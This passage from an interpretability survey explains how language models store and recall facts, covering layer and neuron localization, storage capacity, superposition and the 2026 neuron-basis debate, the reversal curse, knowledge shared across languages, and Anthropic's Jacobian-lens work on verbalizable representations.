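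They also conclude that facts are stored across several layers, but the experiment doesn't show this. A layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. For example, it might join "Angela" to "Merkel" or put the result into a form that later layers can use.

*Fact Finding* comes closer to separating these jobs. Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The stages match the standard account: attention heads in layers 0 and 1 assemble the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later heads carry it to the output. The researchers could not narrow the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer.

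They also ruled out the simplest mechanism, in which a neuron detects "Michael" together with "Jordan" and directly adds all the facts the model stores about Michael Jordan. The five MLP layers didn't seem to do the same job in parallel either, since cutting the connections between them disrupted recall. So at least in this model, looking up the facts takes several layers, even after the model has combined the two names.

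Where a fact appears to be depends heavily on the measurement. For the same Llama facts, the subject's processing ends at layer 4.6 in the first search and at layer 13.9 in the second. It ends at layer 17.7 if the second search gives the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's own latest vectors instead of Gates's. A researcher could therefore fairly report either that Llama retrieves facts in its first few layers or that it can do so past the halfway point. The number of layers in the path hardly changes between the two versions of the second search (9.5 and 9.0), so the amount of processing seems to be a steadier finding than its depth.

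These searches also examine only the subject's position, so they would miss recall at the last position, which Nief and colleagues found in Llama 3.

Even at the subject's position, the final vector doesn't always contain everything the model needs. When Hochman and colleagues kept only that vector and replaced all the earlier ones with Gates's, the model failed on 44.5% of the Llama prompts and 56% of the Qwen prompts. In those cases, later words had presumably drawn on Merkel's vectors at earlier layers.

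### How many facts fit in a model

Within a layer, too, facts seem to share neurons, and the amount that models can store helps to explain why.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten bits can single out one of 1,024 possibilities, so a fact with about a thousand possible answers takes ten bits. A set of F facts with V possible answers each takes at least F × log₂ V bits, and the model needs enough parameters to hold them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the number of parameters trained models needed grew in proportion to this minimum, the slowest growth possible.

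In one of these studies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) estimated the rate at about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how much information the texts contained. John Morris and colleagues (2025) got about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings. The two figures measure different things. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can use all its capacity to memorise them. A model that learns biographies also has to learn how sentences express facts, and the lower figure counts only the facts.

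At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, enough for 1.4 billion ten-bit facts. Llama 2 7B has roughly 350,000 neurons, so that would be 4,000 facts per neuron. A real model surely stores far fewer, since its weights also have to encode grammar and much else. Models also store rare facts less efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li measured only about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. But even a hundredth of the maximum would be 40 facts per neuron.

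The guarantee that Garcia and colleagues proved for their constructed MLPs shows how much a layer gains by sharing neurons. In a layer with m neurons and vectors of length d, the right answer always wins as long as c √(F log F / (m d)) is less than 1. Squaring and rearranging gives

F log F < m d / c².

The layer has a small multiple of m × d weights, so the number of facts it can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. With one fact per neuron, it could hold only m facts. Letting facts share neurons increases this by a factor of d / log F, leaving out the constant c. For vectors of length 4,096 and a million facts, the factor is about 300. Garcia and colleagues reject the older view that individual neurons store facts because it can't explain how many facts real models hold.

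Dugan and colleagues had built such MLPs in a different way. The first part maps each subject to a compressed version of its answer, and the second part expands it. The expanded vector is only approximate, but the MLP still gives the right answer as long as the vector matches that answer better than any other. Their MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction, and their capacity grew at the same rate as that of MLPs trained in the usual way.

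Capacity also depended on the answers, because those with similar vectors are harder to tell apart and take a larger MLP to store. A measure of this difficulty predicted the required size with an R² above 97%. MLPs that pack in more facts were also harder for the rest of a transformer to use. These results show that dense sharing is possible and efficient, but not that training produces the same arrangement.

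### Superposition

Superposition is the best-known explanation of how a network can distinguish more things than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts as directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is active, the activations are (1, 0), and the scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If later neurons ignore negative scores, they detect only the first concept.

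If the first two concepts are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both concepts are still detectable, at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel out. So superposition works well when few of the concepts that share a space are active at once.

Facts meet this condition because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a model never has to retrieve Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token. A model also always benefits from storing more facts, whereas it needs to learn a grammatical rule only once. They therefore chose to study factual recall, where they expected to find a lot of superposition.

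Researchers first suspected superposition because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one explanation, but a neuron could also respond to two things because they have something in common that the researchers missed.

A model can spread a fact over many neurons without superposition. Anthropic distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a model represents something through its parts. For example, a model could represent a purple square with one neuron for purple and another for squares. This representation is distributed, but each neuron has a clear meaning. In superposition, a neuron could contribute to both purple squares and Portuguese verbs, only because the two rarely occur together.

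If superposition is widespread, researchers have to separate the overlapping concepts before they can make sense of single neurons. Sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

### The dispute over neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and the preference nearly disappeared when they removed those neurons. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons.

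Earlier comparisons favoured the learned features partly because they used the wrong baseline, the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. That task, choosing a verb form, tests grammar, but they also repeated the Dallas experiment of Lindsey and colleagues. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

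*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. Nick Cammarata, who makes this argument, helped produce that evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

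The same image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the rough estimate is that 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations.

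Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which the range of things a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined unrelated things at random.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP layers into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role.

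They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

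Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire. They interpreted the added vector with the J-lens, which translates a vector into words the model is poised to say. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

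This is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are hopelessly tangled, but it is compatible with the capacity argument. Two unrelated facts share the "John" neuron, but it is a piece that both need, so the sharing is closer to composition than to superposition.

The best case for learned features starts from the number of neurons involved, because a computation that uses hundreds of thousands of neurons will be hard to follow even if every one is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token for the prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, single-block models, by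 a factor of 1.4 to 6.

inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire's test left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Once this expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. And a small average rise in error could conceal the complete loss of some rare facts, which come up too seldom to affect the average much.

A learned feature can combine many neurons into one unit, so it could make such a computation easier to describe. Nanda and colleagues regarded the success of sparse autoencoders as strong evidence for superposition, because the features these autoencoders find are often interpretable but spread over many neurons. But Arora and colleagues point out that learned features reproduce the model only approximately and leave an error that nobody can interpret. One feature may also split into several, or absorb part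 of another.

Another reply is about the text researchers use to test their descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire work but points out that the field set out to explain and predict unexpected behaviour, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may not predict it well in those situations.

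The two sides disagree less about factual knowledge than their papers' titles suggest. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. This is more encouraging than the conclusion of Nanda and colleagues, who doubted that there was much structure to find in the early layers that look up an athlete's sport. Neither study found a fact in one place, and their results don't directly contradict each other because they used different facts, models and methods.

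A fact that depends on many neurons, and that the model may be able to retrieve in several ways, should be hard to delete. Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide it rather than remove it.

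## Is knowledge tied to the wording and the language in which it was learned?

Some of a model's knowledge seems to depend on the exact form of the question, though some seems to be independent even of the language. A model can often retrieve a fact in more than one way, but it often fails when the question changes in a reasonable way. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when researchers asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Yet if researchers use activations from an English prompt to swap one concept for another inside a model, its French and Chinese answers change to match.

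### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named the first kind of failure, in which a model that learns "A is B" does not also learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, so they knew exactly how each fact had appeared in its training data. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and thirty others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

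For facts trained with the description first, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions in the trained order and 0.1% in the reverse order. For facts trained with the name first, the figures were 50.0% and 0.0%. When given a description from this second group, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger datasets, other models and extra facts shown in both orders did not help.

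GPT-4 easily reverses a fact given in the prompt, so the model's logic is not at fault. The standard account of recall suggests that training on the Barrington sentence makes the film more likely after the director's name by changing what the model looks up for "Daphne Barrington". The model never has to predict the name from the film, so nothing adds the name to what it looks up for the film. ROME's edit to the Space Needle also worked in only one direction.

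In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation by training models to fill in blanks as well as to continue text. This raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. BERT, which always learns by filling in blanks, reached 86%. But when the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%, so the model apparently has to be trained to predict that particular name.

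Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The activations for the two were far apart, and in Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step to an unrelated fact. However, a linear probe would miss a more complicated link between a fact and its reverse.

Newer models have much less trouble with reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text that preceded it in the original passage. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned in writing before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

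In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler possibility is that the answer options let the model use the direction it already knows. A multiple-choice question about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club includes "Oasis" in the prompt, so the model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk comes up. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list some bands and check each one. The reversal curse has therefore become less of a practical problem, but the stored facts may be as one-directional as before.

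Some reversals should fail. For example, "Fido is a dog" doesn't make Fido the right answer to "Name a dog". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only pairs in which the second statement is the inverse of the first, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of".

### Memorised but not extractable

Paraphrases can determine whether a model can use a fact at all, although they did not help GPT-3 reverse one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave details such as birth date, university and employer in six sentences. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

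| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time, but it couldn't answer questions about the biographies. Neither larger models nor more training fixed this. Adding French translations of the biographies raised accuracy on the questions to about 40%, so translation is also a useful kind of variety.

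In the model trained on one wording, a probe reading the activations just after the person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time. Its accuracy stayed that low until the position immediately before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, such as the birth date and the university, rather than from the name alone, which is all a question supplies. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, a probe could read all six attributes almost as soon as the name appeared.

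Shuffling works because it disrupts these accidental cues. If the employer sometimes comes first, the model has only the name to predict it from. The model then has to store the employer at the name, as in the standard account of recall.

The model could also learn to answer questions without varied wording. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one.

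Real facts usually appear in many wordings, so this failure should be rarer in commercial models. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with natural rephrasings, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Rare facts are still harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without written reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the facts it had encoded from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. Rare facts appearing in fewer wordings would explain this gap, although page visits are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data.

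### The same fact in different tasks

Questions can also differ in what they require the model to do with a fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) compared six formats in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. They tracked 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published snapshots.

A model that can recall a fact in one format, such as France's capital, often can't yet recall it in another format that it has broadly mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, recall in the second format had not appeared by the snapshot at which it would be expected if every format used the same stored fact. The figure was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

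Facts that the model could produce when answering an open question or filling in a blank usually carried over to other formats, but facts it could only recognise often did not. The failures may therefore mean only that the model stored some facts weakly, well enough to pick Paris from a list but not to produce it.

The researchers tested whether the strength of each fact and the difficulty of each format were enough to explain the model's log-probabilities. Suppose the model gives Paris a log-probability of −1 in an open question and −2 in a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and gives Canberra −3 in an open question. If the blank is simply a harder format, Canberra should get −4 there. Departures from this additive pattern accounted for 23% of the variation in the final 7B model. Some of them could be a ceiling effect, since a log-probability can't rise above zero, but the result suggests that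 the particular combination of fact and format matters.

Elhelo and colleagues then trained a search to find, for each combination, a small set of neurons and attention heads whose removal would damage that fact in that format and little else. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing these sets cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in the targeted format. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same facts in other formats, fell by at most 8%. The search was designed to find separable parts, so its success doesn't show that two formats share no weights. But such parts would have been hard to find if every format depended on exactly the same weights.

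The experiment also helps explain why written reasoning improves recall. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the set for the tested format cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most important set for another format cut accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. So a model that reasons first seems to recall the fact partly through weights used for other kinds of question.

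### A shared space for meaning

A model's concepts are much more widely shared than these results suggest. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's early layers translate different kinds of input into a common space, its middle layers work in that space, and its last layers translate the result back. They borrowed the name from a theory of the human brain in which one region integrates meaning from sight, hearing and language.

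They first compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. In the middle layers of four models, a sentence's activations were more similar to those of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences. In models also trained on images or sounds, the same held for images and their captions and for sounds and their labels. The activations for "5+3" were close to those for "five plus three" and, to a lesser degree, to those for "two plus six", which has the same value but different numbers.

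To check that the models use this shared space, the researchers also intervened:

- Adding the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese words did.
- At the plus sign in "4=1+", the researchers added the difference between "two" and "three". The model then output "2" instead of "3" and completed the sum with "+1". This worked in more than 90% of cases at the best strength.
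- In Python code, adding the difference between the words "start" and "end" made Llama 2 write "range(0, end)" in place of "range(end)" in up to 67% of cases.

The arithmetic result is the most informative of these. When pushed towards the word "two", the model changed not just the next token but also the rest of the sum, so that the sum was correct.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a complete computation of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the output word. In the parts of the circuit that they labelled multilingual, 20 of the 27 features were active in all three languages.

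The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave that language's word for "cold". Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The first swap took effect only at about four times the natural strength, so the features probably capture only part of the mechanism.

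Translations of the same paragraph also activated some of the same features. This overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference between the two models was most noticeable for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

### Does the shared space lean towards English?

Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 while the model did simple word tasks in languages other than English. In the middle layers, the activations were closer to English words than to words in the language the model was about to output. Other researchers have cited this result both as evidence that models think in English and as evidence that their concepts belong to no language.

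Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text. When Llama 3 was given Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until the last layers. Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed a bias towards Chinese when given English text. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, showed no clear bias, but its internal representations of translations were still close together. So the bias seems to come from the training text, and a model can represent languages in a shared space without favouring one of them.

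The size of the lean toward English also depends on how it is measured. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same activations, including the logit lens and a method that grouped activations by language at each layer, then matched each new activation to the group it most resembled. The logit lens showed much more English than the grouping method, especially in partly multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. The two methods agreed more closely in Apertus, a more multilingual model, where both showed little English.

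This disagreement makes sense because the logit lens expresses every vector as tokens, so it cannot show a concept that belongs to no language. If the concept of largeness is slightly closer to the English "large" than to the French "grand", the logit lens outputs "large", even if the model uses the same vector for both words. Bayazit and colleagues therefore doubt that any of these methods can reveal a single internal language.

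Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position that fits most of this evidence. They think Claude 3.5 Haiku's concepts are multilingual but that it outputs English by default. Its features for largeness connect more directly to the English word than to the French and Chinese words, which depend more on extra features that select the word in each language.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found a related habit in the text that models write. Agents that could call a translation tool often translated a task into English and planned in English. Taking the tool away made their behaviour less consistent across languages, mainly in the three models that relied on it heavily. When told to reason in the task's own language, the models complied less than 1% of the time. A model could have this habit of using English text whether or not its activations lean towards English.

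### Facts that get lost between languages

Models don't reliably give the same facts in each language, though they should if they share concepts across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four open models the same factual questions in several languages, 20 times each. It compared the answers using a distance that is zero when a model gives the same answers equally often in two languages. The average distance ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. Capitals were among the most consistent facts, at 0.13, and people's occupations were among the least, at 0.41.

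Some of this inconsistency between languages is noise, since a model that is unsure may answer differently when asked twice in one language. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn found that such variation is significantly greater in languages with less training text. They also point out that larger models are still inconsistent across languages, but now on harder questions and rarer facts.

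A model can share concepts across languages and still fail to recall a fact in some of them, because it has to get from the question to the concept and then from the concept to an answer. Suppose someone asks in Bulgarian for the occupation of a minor Swedish politician. The early layers have to turn the Cyrillic spelling of the name into roughly the vector that the Latin spelling produces. The MLP layers can then add the occupation, and the last layers have to find the Bulgarian word for it. The model may have multilingual concepts of Sweden, politics and occupations and still fail at the first step, because the name rarely appeared in Cyrillic in its training data.

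The Cyrillic name may also produce a key that only partly overlaps with the stored one, so that the lookup returns the occupation weakly, mixed with facts about other people. Training has had many chances to align the versions of a word like "small", which is common in every major language, but few chances to align those of an obscure name. This may be why models do better on capitals than on occupations.

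Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, provide the best evidence for this explanation. They found that how well models could translate the names of the subjects and the answers strongly predicted whether the models gave consistent facts across languages. Adding the subject's English name to prompts in other languages substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. An English name could not have supplied a fact that was missing from the weights.

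Putting retrieved knowledge into words can also depend on the language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) found a small set of features in the final layers that help to determine the output language, and changing them switched the output from one language to another. A model could therefore retrieve the right occupation and still not reliably produce the Bulgarian word for it.

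Still, a fact that the model recalls with an English name might be stored in a form it can retrieve only through English, with separate copies for other languages in which it has read the fact often enough. Elhelo and colleagues consider it largely unanswered whether languages share the weights that store facts. They cite Yihong Liu and others, who followed OLMo 7B through training and found that how often a fact appeared predicted its recall better than transfer from other languages did. That suggests the model learns much of its knowledge separately in each language.

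The amount of knowledge a model shares across languages may not be fixed. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages and compared ways of training models to answer consistently. No method was best on every measure. A method that rewarded agreement across languages carried over best to free-form answers and to new languages in a multilingual model, and it was associated with less specialisation by language inside the model.

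## How much of a model's internal state is held in words?

A concept that works in English, French and Chinese could still be held in words inside the model, just as a trilingual person might do all their planning in one language. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that help test this by turning activations into text. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of tokens, and a natural language autoencoder produces several paragraphs of prose. The results suggest that a small part of the internal state corresponds closely to words and matters a great deal for some tasks, while a lot of competent processing happens outside it.

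### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced that assumption with a measurement of how a small change in the activations affects the output. For each layer ℓ, they computed a matrix:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

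Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the end of the model at position t′. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the final vector changes per tiny change in each entry of the earlier one. E is an average over the positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts similar to the model's training data.

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

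lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Each token has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model more likely, on average, to say the token now or later.

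Averaging across texts separates a concept from its use in any one text. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "8" by 3 in a text with the question "How many legs does a spider have?" and doesn't affect "8" in nine other texts. The push also raises the score of "spider" by 1 in all ten texts. From the first text alone, the direction would seem to stand for "8". Averaged over all ten, the push raises "8" by 0.3 and "spider" by 1, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

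In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens produces mostly noise, and in the last few layers it gives the next token. In the layers between, it often gives words that the model never writes. In one test, Sonnet had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange". When Sonnet instead had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

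### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can match any activation, and it would be trivial to say in that sense that activations consist of words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors. They define the J-space as the set of positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part is the nearest point in this set, and the rest is the remainder. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the activations' variance.

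The first experiments tested whether the J-space controls what the model reports. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet answered "Soccer", which had ranked high in the lens just before the answer. The researchers then swapped the activations' values along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

This result is not very surprising, since the lens selects directions that make a model say particular words. A harder test starts from concept vectors obtained without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Sonnet's activations just before it replied to requests such as "Tell me about rugby", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a J-space part, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same strength and used each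 to swap one concept for another.

They ran a similar test on silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the output from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

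The split version of this test used 90 questions and a vector for each unspoken concept, derived from prompts that hinted at that concept in different ways. The J-space part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
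| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

To check whether the "spider" vector changes the answer directly because it contains a bit of "8", the researchers compared swaps of the unspoken concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the layers, by a median of about 17%, which fits a model that identifies the spider first and then works out the number of legs. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 about eight layers later on a scale of 100, and 49 only near the end.

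Planning also passes through the J-space. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed the ending to "morning light." The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning," so the swap did more than replace one output word with another.

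### What the model can do without the J-space

A model can do some tasks without using the J-space, even when it contains relevant information. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

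In other cases, the information isn't in the J-space until a task requires it. Language models keep track of the number of characters in a line so they can break lines at a regular width. While Sonnet was doing this, no number tokens appeared in the lens. When Sonnet was asked how long the line was, they did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where it broke lines. The model apparently has the count in one form for breaking lines and puts it in another when it has to state the number.

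Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Sonnet could still judge grammar, classify sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. It translated, summarised and wrote sonnets much worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its text was usually still fluent but more generic. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

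The results for factual recall are mixed. The researchers count one-step recall among the automatic tasks, and the multiple-choice scores support this. But scores on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell below Haiku's. This resembles the finding that models can often recognise a fact in one format without being able to produce it in another. Trivia questions also tend to describe things indirectly, so some may take two steps to answer. The results establish only that the model can still pick a known fact from a list.

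### Does the model think in words?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words might have a special status because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to hold intermediate results in a format already close to the vocabulary. If this is right, a model that also generates images might develop a visual counterpart to the J-space. Training a model only on what it would say if asked to reflect also changed its behaviour when nobody asked, which is consistent with this link between speech and silent reasoning.

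Still, the experiments don't establish that the model thinks in words. The J-space holds 7% of the variance, but that doesn't mean 7% of the model's thinking is verbal or that the other 93% is background. Variance measures squared length, so a J-space part with 6.25% of the variance is a quarter as long as the whole vector (0.25² = 0.0625). More importantly, a component's effect depends on what later layers do with it. The small J-space part determines which sport the model names, while the count that controls line breaks has its effect outside the J-space.

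The lens also has vectors only for single tokens. If the unspoken step is photosynthesis, which takes more than one token, the lens can show at most "phot". A "template lens" built for about 12,700 common words gets around this by using the average activations just before each word in passages written to lead up to that word. When the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, using this lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the first token of each name didn't work.

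Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda gives an example of how the vocabulary limits what the lens can find. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The lens ranked these tokens high after ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a song. Steering against them made the model worse at recognising puns and rhymes. The finding is preliminary, but a similar representation could exist in an English-language model and go unnoticed because no single token matches it.

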